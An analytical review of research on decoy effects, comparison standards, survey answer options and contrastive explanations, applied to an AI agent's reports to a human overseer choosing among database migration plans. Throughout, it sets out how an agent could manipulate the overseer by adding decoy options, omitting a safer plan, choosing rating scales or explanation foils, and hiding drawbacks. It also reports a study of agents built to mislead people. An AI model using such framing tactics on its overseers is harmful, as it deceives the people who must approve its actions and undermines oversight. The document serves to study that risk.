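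People may also be drawing sensible conclusions from the list. The economist Birger Wernerfelt (1995) pointed out that shoppers may know roughly where their tastes stand compared with other people's without knowing which product suits them. Someone who wants an average amount of safety, but has no idea whether 2 percent or 6 percent is average, can reasonably pick the middle option if the range on sale reflects what people want. Emir Kamenica (2008) modeled a market in which shoppers learn from a firm's product line in this way. In this model, the firm can have a reason to stock an excessively good and expensive product purely to raise demand for the others.

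An overseer who reasons this way treats the agent's list as evidence of what is normal. This is reasonable if the list surveys the possible plans neutrally, but a mistake if the agent chose the plans to make P look good. Telling the overseer how the agent compiled the list should therefore weaken the effect.

But inference probably isn't the main cause. Simonson printed the full market range beside each attribute, so students could see that calculators had between 6 and 98 functions, and the effects still appeared. They also appear with gambles, where a person who reads "a 28 percent chance of $33" can learn little from the other gambles.

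### The replication dispute

By 2014, marketing courses and popular books regularly covered the decoy effect. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reported 38 studies suggesting that the effect mostly occurs when people compare bare numbers.

Frederick and colleagues' gamble experiments show the difference most clearly. In one, 507 people chose between a 73 percent chance of $197 and a 28 percent chance of $516. Some also saw a decoy slightly worse than the riskier gamble, a 23 percent chance of $507. When participants saw the probabilities as numbers, the decoy doubled the riskier gamble's share, from 14 to 28 percent. When they saw them as shaded parts of a wheel, its share differed by no more than two points with and without the decoy. In a second experiment with 791 people, the decoy raised the share from 21 to 37 percent with numbers and made almost no difference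 with wheels.

They found something similar with televisions. When people saw picture quality as a number, a decoy raised the target's share from 33 to 57 percent. When they saw sample pictures instead, the decoy lowered it from 53 to 35 percent. That reversal was only marginally significant, and a follow-up with about 4,000 people found no effect with pictures, though it again found the decoy effect with numbers.

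Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant decoy effect in four of the five that used only numbers and in two of five that combined numbers with a picture, a wheel or a description. They found no significant effect in 27 others, in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or read descriptions.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, had even less success producing the effect. In 91 attempts across 23 product classes, they found 11 reliable effects, fewer than expected given their studies' statistical power. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

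Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that none of this was surprising, because people often have stronger reasons for choosing than a decoy can supply, and a decoy does nothing if nobody notices that it is worse. He also thought that most of Yang and Lynn's studies had not tested the effect properly. Lee (2014), a writer for Stanford's business school, describes one of Simonson's own examples, in which 95 people chose between paper shredders. The share choosing the faster, more expensive shredder rose from about 21 to 36 percent when a third model, slower and more expensive than that one, was added. With so few people, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

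Huber, Payne and Puto also replied, arguing that the effect appears when people are close to indifferent between target and competitor, when both attributes matter about equally, when the decoy isn't too unappealing, and when people can easily see that the target beats it. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) regard the first condition as a clear limitation of the research, which had studied only people close to indifferent.

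That limitation is partly reassuring for an overseer. A decoy can tip the choice between P and Q, which differ by the equivalent of one day of work, but is unlikely to persuade anyone to choose P over S. Leaving out S has a much stronger effect. But people can feel indifferent because they haven't worked out what they want, and then the loss may be larger. Suppose the company would really accept three days of work to remove a point of risk. P is then equivalent to 22 days of work and Q to 15, so an unsure overseer whom R tips towards P loses the equivalent of seven days.

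The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both expect the effect when the options are in a small table of numbers and one row is plainly worse than another, and neither expects much of an effect when the options are photographs of hotel rooms. They disagree mainly about which of these is more like ordinary life.

### Order, layout and reversals

Later work has shown that the effect can occur with pictures and fail to occur with numbers. Hasan and colleagues review experiments that found it with bar charts and with rectangles whose areas people had to compare. They also describe an experiment in which people chose between tasks whose difficulty and length were given as numbers, and the decoy slightly reduced the target's share.

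The order of the options can reverse a decoy's effect. Hasan and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the rectangle experiments, in which the decoy strongly helped the target in three of the six possible orders and strongly hurt it in two. In both orders where it hurt, the competitor was between the target and the decoy. People probably compare neighbouring options most readily, so a decoy is much less useful when it is separated from its target.

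Hasan and colleagues then tested order, layout and the choice between numbers and graphics in a single experiment. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, which guards against publishing only successful results. They recruited 2,293 Americans online, and each made twelve choices among goods such as apartments, laptops and paper towels. The decoy effect was robust across the conditions, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics. It did not depend on whether the options ran down the page or across it.

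This is the best single piece of evidence that the effect is real, and it fits a moderate reading of the dispute. The main test compared how often people chose an option when the decoy favoured it with how often they chose its rival, so it mostly measures the influence of whoever chooses the decoy, which is the agent's role. The researchers also gave every good two attributes on which more was better, which makes a bad option easier to spot than it would be in most real reports. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) still describes it as unclear why the effect arises in some domains and not others.

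### Doctors choosing treatments

Extra options affect even doctors, whose expertise should help if the problem is not knowing what one wants. Schwartz and Chapman (1999) reported a decoy effect in doctors' choices between medicines. According to Frederick and colleagues' survey of the research, the medicines differed in effectiveness and in the probability of side effects, both given as numbers.

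In *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), Redelmeier and Shafir found a different effect when they gave family doctors the case of a patient with a painful hip whom the doctor was about to refer to a specialist. Some doctors could also try one more medicine, while others had two to choose from. Doctors with two medicines were less likely to prescribe either. Neurologists and neurosurgeons showed a similar pattern in decisions about surgery on the arteries of the neck.

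The second medicine made it harder to decide what to prescribe, and some doctors avoided that decision by making the referral without a new medicine. Neither medicine was clearly worse than the other, so neither was a decoy. The result still violates regularity, because adding an option raised the share of doctors who chose referral alone. An agent could produce the same result by listing two safe, slow plans that are hard to tell apart. An overseer who can't decide between them may settle for P, particularly if the agent has marked it as recommended.

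### A chatbot that made the decoy work

An overseer who distrusts a list of options might ask a chatbot about it. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), describes a trial in which asking a chatbot made matters worse. In August 2025 BIT, a British organisation that runs experiments on policy and behaviour, gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of choices. Some of them had help from a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model by today's standards.

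The decoy test offered an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print and online subscription for $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125. Among people without the chatbot, the decoy did not make the $125 bundle more popular. The online subscription's share was about 10 points lower with the decoy, but those points must have gone to the decoy.

BIT notes that this result differs from earlier studies, but it fits Frederick and colleagues' attempts to repeat a well-known experiment with the same kind of offer. In the original, with 59 business students, adding a print-only decoy raised the bundle's share from 43 to 72 percent. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the experiment with picnickers, the bundle's share went from 26 to 23 percent with the decoy, and in an online survey of about 2,000 people it went from 25 to 21 percent.

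The decoy had much more influence on people who had to message the chatbot before answering. The share of them choosing the online subscription fell from roughly 85 to 55 percent when the decoy was present. The chatbot's advice in BIT's own tests may explain why. With two options, it warned that the expensive bundle might be there to influence the reader and steered people towards the cheaper online subscription. When the decoy was added, the chatbot correctly identified it and explained that the decoy pushed people towards the bundle, but then recommended the bundle because it was better than the decoy.

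A version of the chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers didn't reliably change the decoy's influence. The groups also didn't differ on a later decoy question about gym membership, which everyone answered without a chatbot.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 70 percent of people who had to use the chatbot finished the survey, compared with 94 percent of those without it, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this difference could greatly weaken or even reverse some of its results. Newer models may also give better advice, although language models can show decoy effects too, as a later section describes. Still, despite having knowledge of decoys, the chatbot used the decoy as a reason, much as Simonson's students did.

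### Which reports invite the effect

A decoy is most likely to work when a report gives the overseer a table of numbers that compares a few options on two attributes of about equal importance, and one row is plainly worse than the row next to it. The five database plans fit this description well, as do tables that compare suppliers by price and delivery time, or software components by speed and memory use. An agent usually estimates such figures itself and decides which rows go next to each other.

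Showing options on a chart does not reliably prevent a decoy effect. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), from the French data-visualization research group Aviz, describes three experiments in which people chose among options shown as points on a scatterplot. Two gave good evidence of a decoy effect and the third was inconclusive. A scatterplot makes it easy to see that one point is worse than another on both dimensions, so it may be more like a table than like Frederick and colleagues' photographs.

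The effect should be weaker when overseers can look at the options themselves. Someone choosing among three designs for a web page is likely to judge each one directly. The multiple-choice questions that coding agents ask are probably closer to this case, since they usually describe each option in a few words, such as the praise for PostgreSQL in Google's example. In such cases, a bad option may even make people less likely to choose the better option it resembles. In one of Frederick and colleagues' studies, fewer people chose grape drink after tasting a watered-down version of it, though the drop was only marginally significant. Similarly, a description of how R once corrupted a customer's data could put an overseer off all quick migrations, including P.

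The decoy effect is harder to predict in long technical reports. Huber and colleagues expected that more options and attributes would make it harder to notice that one option is worse than another. In a table with thirty rows and eight columns, few overseers would notice unaided that P beats R on every attribute. But the agent also writes the text around the table and can point this out.

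## How comparison standards and answer options change ratings

An overseer often rates or approves a single plan without choosing among several. Any other plans on the page then serve only as a standard of comparison. If P gets a seven out of ten beside one set of alternatives and a four beside another, the alternatives have changed how good P seems. The overseer may still rank P and Q in the same order, whereas a decoy changes that order. The difference in marks matters if the company approves anything above a certain mark or compares marks from different reports.

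### Range and rank

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge an item in two ways at once. They consider where it falls between the worst and the best items they have in mind, and how many of those items it beats. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, write this range-frequency theory as a weighted sum:

judgment of x = w × F(x) + (1 − w) × H(x)

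H(x), the range part, is the distance from the worst item to x divided by the distance from the worst item to the best. F(x), the rank part, is (r − 1) / (n − 1), where r is the rank of x counting up from the worst of n items. Both parts run from 0 to 1. In experiments, the weight w is usually about 0.5. Multiplying the result by 9 and adding 1 gives a mark from 1 to 10.

Since a lower cost is better, the range part for P is the highest cost minus P's cost, divided by the highest cost minus the lowest. P's cost is 13 whatever the alternatives, but its range part changes with them. Compared with R and doing nothing, P has the lowest cost, so its range part is (45 − 13) / (45 − 13), or 1. Compared with S and Q, it has the highest cost, so its range part is (13 − 13) / (13 − 8.5), or 0.

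| Plans shown with P | Range part | Rank part | Predicted mark for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, do nothing | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| S, Q | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S, Q, R | 0.36 | 0.33 | 4.1 |
| S, Q, R, do nothing | 0.88 | 0.50 | 7.2 |

A single terrible option can change the range part. Adding "do nothing" to the other four plans stretches the scale to a cost of 45, which makes P look close to the best. The rank part depends on how many options P beats. If the agent shows only P, S and doing nothing, P's predicted mark is again 7.2. Adding three plans that are worse than P but better than doing nothing would raise it to 8.5. Both lists include S, so an overseer choosing a plan would still pick S, but an overseer marking only P would give it a higher mark when the three plans are added.

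Birnbaum and Rouvere tested the rank part of Parducci's theory by asking 325 people to imagine finding a list of 22 salaries that their employer paid for the same job, and to rate from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each. Two versions of the list ran from $40,000 to $52,000, but the salaries clustered in different places, so $46,000 was ninth from the bottom of one and fourteenth from the bottom of the other. People rated $46,000 higher on the list where it ranked higher. The average salary was also slightly higher on that list, so people who judged $46,000 against the average should have rated it no higher there. Changing the top and bottom salaries also changed the ratings, and of the six theories compared, only Parducci's fitted all the results.

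The table shows the marks an overseer would give if the plans on the page were their only standard. Real overseers have some idea of what a database move should cost, so their marks should be closer together.

### Judging one option alone or two together

An approval screen often shows only one plan. This is close to what psychologists call separate evaluation, in which people judge an option on its own. Showing a list of plans is joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side.

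In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces than the smaller set.

| | Smaller set, all intact | Larger set, some pieces broken |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
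| Students who saw both | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 31 usable pieces is a lot, but everyone knows that broken crockery is bad. Seeing both sets makes the number of pieces easy to judge too. The same pattern appeared with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for seven ounces overflowing a small cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in a cup that was too big, while those who saw both offered more for the eight ounces.

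Hsee's less-is-better effect has held up fairly well. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference summary, reports a repeat of three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. In all three, people who judged one option alone favoured the lesser one, though the effect for ice cream was less than half its original size. The evidence that seeing both options corrects the judgment was weaker, and people who saw both dinner sets did not reliably prefer the larger one.

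Hsee also found that a description can supply the comparison when no second option is present. Some of the 83 students in that study imagined receiving a $45 scarf from a shop whose scarves cost between $5 and $50. Others imagined receiving a $55 coat from a shop whose coats cost between $50 and $500. The scarf group rated the giver as more generous than the coat group did, at 5.63 against 5.00 on a scale that went up to 6. An agent can likewise choose the category it uses to describe P. "The safest plan our current contractor offers" may be true of P even though another contractor would carry out S.

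### What people need to know to judge a number

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, measured how much a rating depends on background information. They asked 294 students to each rate one university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given the applicant's score on an unfamiliar foreign exam. Some students knew nothing else about the exam, some knew the average score, and some knew the best and worst scores.

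| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students without background information gave the worst possible score and the best nearly the same rating. Those who knew the average mostly sorted scores into good and bad, and those who knew the range used much more of the rating scale.

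An agent can exploit this by choosing which of its numbers to put in context. If P's 6 percent risk is high for a database move, the agent does best to state the figure without a comparison, since an overseer who can't tell whether it is high will tend to treat it as average. P's four days are easier to judge, and the overseer is likely to notice that this is short. So even when S is available, P does better if the agent presents it alone. But a plan with an obvious drawback and a merit that is hard to judge does better when presented beside a rival that lacks the merit.

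Background information can also change ratings in the way a rival option does. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which 202 students priced two CD players, one holding 5 discs with 0.003 percent sound distortion and the other holding 20 discs with 0.01 percent. Students who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc player ($256 against $212), while those who saw both offered more for the 5-disc player ($228 against $204). Another group was told that distortion on the market ran from 0.002 to 0.012 percent. These students offered more for the 5-disc player whether they saw one player ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186).

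The overseer of the database move could likewise be told that comparable moves carry risks of between 2 and 8 percent. This range would make P's risk easier to judge without a description of S, but someone has to decide which moves count as comparable. If the agent decides, it can widen the range by including a few reckless moves.

### When a comparison corrects a judgment

Showing overseers two plans instead of one may not make their verdicts reliable. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether people judge reliably either way. A Conversable Economist blog post of the same title (2018) quotes his reasons for doubt. People who see one option may ignore something important because they can't judge it, while people who see two may give too much weight to a difference because it is easy to see. For example, buyers can easily see that 0.003 percent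 distortion is lower than 0.01 percent, but most don't know whether they could hear the difference. Sunstein adds that sellers can manipulate people either way.

A comparison corrects a judgment when it reveals a difference that will affect the outcome and that the overseer couldn't have judged from one option alone. Showing S beside P does this because S halves a real risk of losing data without taking longer. But a comparison distorts judgment when the difference is conspicuous and has little effect. If the database answers queries in three milliseconds under one plan and nine under another, the second plan looks three times as slow, though users may never notice.

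Hsee gives a related example in which a novelist has written two versions of a book and asks a critic which to publish. The critic reads both, but each reader will read only one, so the critic may prefer the version that readers would enjoy less. An overseer comparing two web page designs is in the critic's position, since visitors will see only one. In the database case, the overseer's company bears the loss whether or not anyone compares the plans, so comparing the risks side by side is much more useful.

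Sometimes neither verdict is clearly wrong. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, people judged settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When people compared the settlements side by side, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split as more acceptable. *Are nudges getting a fair shot?* reports a similar shift in judgments of public policy. In side-by-side comparisons, people strongly preferred information campaigns and other traditional measures to nudges, which steer behaviour without much deliberation. The preference was much weaker when people judged each alone. An agent that decides whether to present a second option can therefore influence the verdict even on questions of value, where no cost formula would show that anyone had erred.

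### Answer options in surveys

Survey researchers measure how much the offered answers matter by giving different versions of a question to comparable groups and comparing the results. The main limitation, as Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, is that a difference shows that the wording matters but usually not which wording is better, because opinions have no independent record to check them against. In the database example, the cost formula serves as that record.

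In a study published in *Science* in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked 171 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Only 2.4 percent named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Schuman and Scott gave another 178 people a list of those four problems and told them they could name a different one if they preferred. Even with that option, 60 percent chose from the list, including 32 percent who chose public schools. Coding agents similarly add a free-text box to their questions, and the result suggests that overseers will often leave it empty even when they could fill it in.

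An open question can also miss considerations that people care about. In an earlier experiment by Schuman and Stanley Presser on the most important things for children to learn, about 62 percent of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list, while about 5 percent offered it without one. Many of the others may have valued it but not thought to mention it. A list can remind overseers of such considerations.

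Schuman and Presser also found that when an interviewer offered a middle answer such as "about the same as now", the share of people giving it was typically 10 to 20 percentage points higher than when they had to volunteer it. The balance between the two opposing sides usually changed little. According to *Middle alternatives revisited*, people often choose the middle answer to say "I don't know". If an agent offers "approve with minor changes" between approval and rejection, some overseers may choose it because they don't know what to decide, and the agent will treat the answer as permission.

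Schuman and Presser found that adding a bare "or do you oppose this?" to a question made little difference, but that giving people a reason to oppose the proposal moved answers toward opposition. The survey researcher Stanley Payne published an example in 1951. When asked whether most manufacturers could avoid laying off workers in slack periods, 63 percent of people said yes. When the question added "or do you think layoffs are unavoidable?", only 35 percent said manufacturers could avoid them. Adding "or not?" to "Shall I go ahead with P?" thus barely changes the question, but adding "or spend another day looking for something safer?" may well change the answer.

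Respondents can draw information even from the range of a numerical scale. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group 16 percent reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38 percent in the second. Respondents seem to have assumed that the researchers had centred the scale on the usual amount, and to have answered accordingly. The scale also influenced later judgments, since people whose answers fell near the top of the low scale rated television as more important in their lives.

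An agent could ask before it starts, "How much risk of data loss would you accept?" P's 6 percent looks cautious if the choices run from "under 5 percent" to "over 20 percent", but extreme if they run from "under 0.5 percent" to "over 3 percent". An overseer who treats the choices as a guide to normal practice will give a different instruction depending on which set they see, and the agent can later cite that instruction as the overseer's own preference.

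In a 2012 comment in *Survey Practice*, Schuman describes one way to handle a dispute over wording. A medical society wanted a survey of support for research on animals from pounds, and Schuman agreed to run it only if an opponent of the practice helped write the questions. The two sides settled all but two of their disagreements. For those two, Schuman gave each side's wording to part of the sample. The wording made little difference in one case but clearly changed the answers in the other, so both sides had to decide how to report the result.

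### Experts and accountable overseers

Survey respondents often have weak opinions and lose nothing by answering carelessly, while an overseer may have moved dozens of databases and may lose a job over a bad approval. In most of the older survey experiments, interviewers also read the questions aloud, but overseers usually read from a screen. *The Science of Asking Questions* (2003) notes that seeing questions may reduce the effects of their order.

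People who know a subject seem to be less swayed by the comparisons they are shown. Hsee expected people in the ice cream trade to value eight ounces more than seven without seeing both, though the study didn't test them. Hsee and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the range of examples affected ratings only of unfamiliar things. In the salary experiment, too, some participants' own standards overrode the list. Of the 325 participants, 34 gave every salary the lowest rating, and some of them commented that nobody could live on such pay. Another 14 gave every salary the highest rating, and some of them commented that all the salaries were unbelievably high. Among participants who worked full time, the ratings of those earning under $40,000 fitted a range of roughly $27,000 to $58,000, while the ratings of those earning $85,000 or more fitted a range of about $39,000 to $69,000.

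Experience doesn't remove the effect entirely. Conversable Economist describes an experiment in which inexperienced baseball card traders who saw only one package offered more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three cheaper ones. Experienced traders made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

Firm opinions protect people from some effects of question design more than others. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* describes earlier research in which the format of health questions influenced older people less than younger ones, probably because older people had already formed views about their health. But in 1988 Jon Krosnick and Schuman examined a large set of survey experiments and found that people with strong and certain opinions were less drawn to an added middle option but not generally less susceptible to other changes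 in the question.

The evidence on accountability is less direct. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability improves judgment only under certain conditions. It works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision, to an audience that cares about accuracy and whose view they don't know. It can also push people towards whatever is easiest to defend, as happened with Simonson's students and the decoys. A mark of nine for P is easy to defend if the report shows P beating every alternative it includes.

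Fatigue could cancel some of the benefit of expertise. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people standard decision problems through a chatbot. Some first answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to keep track of several performers whose fees and ratings the chatbot described only in relation to one another. The second group reported more mental effort. In some problems, they were also more influenced by the wording of the options or by which option the chatbot presented as the current arrangement. The study didn't test range or rank effects, but an overseer who reaches the approval screen after an hour of technical messages is probably in a similar state.

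Expertise also has to cover the particular number in the report. A database engineer may know at once that a 6 percent risk of losing data is far too high, and no choice of alternatives is likely to make it look acceptable. The same engineer may have no idea whether an agent's "robustness score" of 82 is good, and will have to judge it against whatever alternatives the agent presents.

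## Explanations of the form "why this rather than that"

When an overseer asks the agent to justify its choice, the answer brings in another comparison, because a reason for choosing P is usually a reason for choosing it over something else. "It only takes four days" is a reason to prefer P to Q, but not to S, which also takes four days.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question has an unspoken part, a set of alternatives he called the contrast class. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of leaving it alone. Each version needs a different answer. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks and not other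 places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton held that a good answer cites a difference between the causes of what happened (the fact) and those of the alternative (the foil). *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper co-written by the computer scientist Tim Miller, gives an example of an answer that fails to do this. Someone asks why Mr. Jones opened the window and is told that he was hot. This doesn't help if the questioner expected him to turn on the air conditioner, since being hot explains that equally well.

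Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), brought these ideas into AI research and called contrastive explanation one of the field's most important findings. It also notes that some philosophers disagree. They think that people often ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and ask contrastive questions mainly when something surprises them.

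### The foil decides which reasons appear

Lipton thought contrastive questions were easier to answer than plain ones, because the answer can leave out everything the fact and the foil have in common. This makes explanations shorter, but it also lets whoever chooses the foil determine which reasons appear.

| Question | In P's favour | Against P | What the agent still has to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
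| Why P rather than R? | 1 day faster, 1 point less risk | Nothing | Nothing |
| Why P rather than doing nothing? | 24 points less risk | 4 more days of work | That 24 points of risk matter more than 4 days |
| Why P rather than Q? | 5 days faster | 4 points more risk | That 5 days matter more than 4 points of risk |
| Why P rather than S? | Nothing | 3 points more risk | There is no good argument |

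P's 6 percent risk counts in its favour in the first two rows and against it in the last two. The agent can therefore present P's main weakness as a strength without changing the figure.

The agent can also hide a weakness by choosing a foil that shares it. Suppose P and R would both take the company's website offline for a night. The agent can fully explain why P is better than R without mentioning this, and an overseer who reads only that explanation may not find out until the site goes down.

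Some contrastive questions compare two occasions instead of two options. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls the comparison case in such a question a surrogate. An overseer might ask why the agent chose a quick plan for this database when it chose a slow one last month. If the agent picks the earlier case itself, it can choose one that makes today's decision look careful.

### Guessing which foil the overseer has in mind

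Most people who ask "why P?" don't name a foil, so the agent has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people make this guess, using 200 participants and 15 short scenes. In one scene, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The questioner might want to know why Sally and not Frank opened it, why she opened it at all, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Versions of the scene differed in details such as who was hot and which method worked better.

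About a quarter of the participants chose the alternative, or foil, that they thought the questioner meant. The others judged the same alternatives in one of three ways: what could happen next, what was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted the choice of foil, accounting for 67 percent of the variation, compared with 37 percent for closeness and 33 percent for what could happen next. People seem to choose a foil by considering what would have been a natural alternative, knowing what happened.

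Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B picked the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2 in 10. The much smaller Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B picked it in 6 and 5, and random guessing would average 5. In the stricter of two analyses, no model's judgments about what could have happened predicted its choice of foil better than a uniform guess. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest an agent can misread an overseer's question without trying to mislead.

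An agent might also have a reason to misread the question. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that explainers may prefer foils for which they have a coherent explanation, though they didn't test this. If so, an agent asked "why P?" would tend to answer "why P rather than R?", which is the easiest question in the table.

One way to avoid guessing is to answer for every plausible foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) takes this approach for agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. When the user names no foil, the explanation includes any reason that bears on at least one alternative the agent could have taken. In the database example, the explanation would cover S if S was among the agent's options. It would also be longer, which loses some of the advantage of using a contrast.

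### Foils that help people judge

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in which the foil is the AI's prediction of what a person would choose. The researchers trained a model on laypeople's earlier choices to make this prediction. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, that the AI suggested pilates, and that pilates does more for flexibility.

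The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Each person answered five questions alone, then fourteen with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Help during the middle fourteen questions | Correct afterwards, without help (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| AI's suggestion with reasons, no foil | 39 |
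| Suggestion contrasted with a random exercise | 41 |
| Suggestion contrasted with the person's own first answer | 43 |
| Suggestion contrasted with a predicted human answer | 47 |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw reasons without a foil. Their advantage over those who saw a random foil was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues think this is partly because even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable choice for most of the characters. A random foil would probably do worse if most of the options were absurd.

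But the predicted foil didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers made the AI wrong on about two questions in seven. On those questions, people followed its wrong suggestion 58 percent of the time, whether they saw the predicted foil or no foil. Across all the groups with AI help, 14 percent of answers to those questions were right, compared with 29 percent among people without help.

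Buçinca and colleagues explain this by noting that when the AI was wrong, its foil was also wrong and usually even worse. People compared two bad options and picked the better one, as an overseer in the database example does when comparing P with R. The experiment therefore can't show whether a foil better than the AI's suggestion would have helped people reject that suggestion.

An earlier study, *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), comes closer to testing that. It presents explanations for a robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people. For each of these goals, the planning program looks for another route that does better on that goal. It then uses a template to report how much the robot could gain by taking the other route, what it would lose, and that it judged the gain not worth the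 loss.

The participants were given a price for each second of travel, each collision and each intrusion, much like the formula for the database plans. They had to say whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. It was the best in half the scenarios, and in the other half the robot had planned its route using different priorities. All the participants saw the robot's route and its expected results, but only half also saw the explanations, which included one to three alternative routes.

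Sukkerd and colleagues analysed 297 answers from 99 people and found that the explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. Their statistical model implies that, for a typical person and question, the chance of recognising a good route rose from about 68 to 89 percent, and the chance of recognising that a better route existed rose from about 44 to 75 percent. The second improvement matters more for oversight, because without the explanations people did slightly worse than a coin toss when the robot's priorities differed from theirs.

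In the database move, this method could never use R as a foil for P, since R doesn't improve on P in any way. A search for a plan with less risk could find S, but S wouldn't fit the template, because the agent would have to write that choosing S would halve the risk and make nothing else worse. An overseer who read that would be very unlikely to approve P.

The designer must still decide how big an improvement a foil should offer, so that the robot doesn't contrast its route with a nearly identical one. If the target for the database were a cut in risk of at least four points, S would fall short by one point and the program would show Q. Sukkerd and colleagues allow a foil to miss the target at a penalty, but don't say how to choose the target. They also assumed in the experiment that the robot's estimates of time and collisions were honest and that only its priorities differed from the user's.

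Winikoff's experiment measured trust, and its results were less clear. Its contrastive explanations leave out every reason that doesn't separate the choice from the foil. In one example, an agent explains why it fetched its own staff card on the way to get coffee. The full explanation has six parts, covering the coffee shop and an absent colleague. The explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card has only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

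After excluding careless and inconsistent responses, Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some got full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. People trusted both machines more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 and 3.67 against 3.17 on a five-point scale. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who got no explanation.

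When people compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, a robot flipped a pancake. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that people weren't expecting a toss, and concludes that a foil has to match what the user expected.

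Both machines in this experiment behaved properly, so more trust was a good result. The same increase would be harmful if the overseer were reading about P.

### Explanations that persuade people to choose badly

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) built agents to mislead people with the kinds of explanation that people like. Fifty participants each chose a route from maps showing several routes and their travel times. An agent then recommended a route that served its own interests and was typically longer, and the participants chose again. One agent used contrast, comparing its route only with slower ones and never mentioning the routes that were as good or better.

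This agent changed people's choices more than 43 percent of the time, as did one that gave long, truthful but uninformative lectures about traffic and topography. An agent that recited formulas changed them 15 percent of the time, and one that flattered people changed them 18 percent of the time. A fifth agent also recommended a bad route, but gave no reasons and showed a table of the routes ranked by speed. It changed people's choices 10.7 percent of the time. At the end, 38 percent of participants said they would install the contrastive agent in their car.

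The map showed the better routes and their times throughout. Listing S in a report may therefore not be enough if the explanation compares P only with R.

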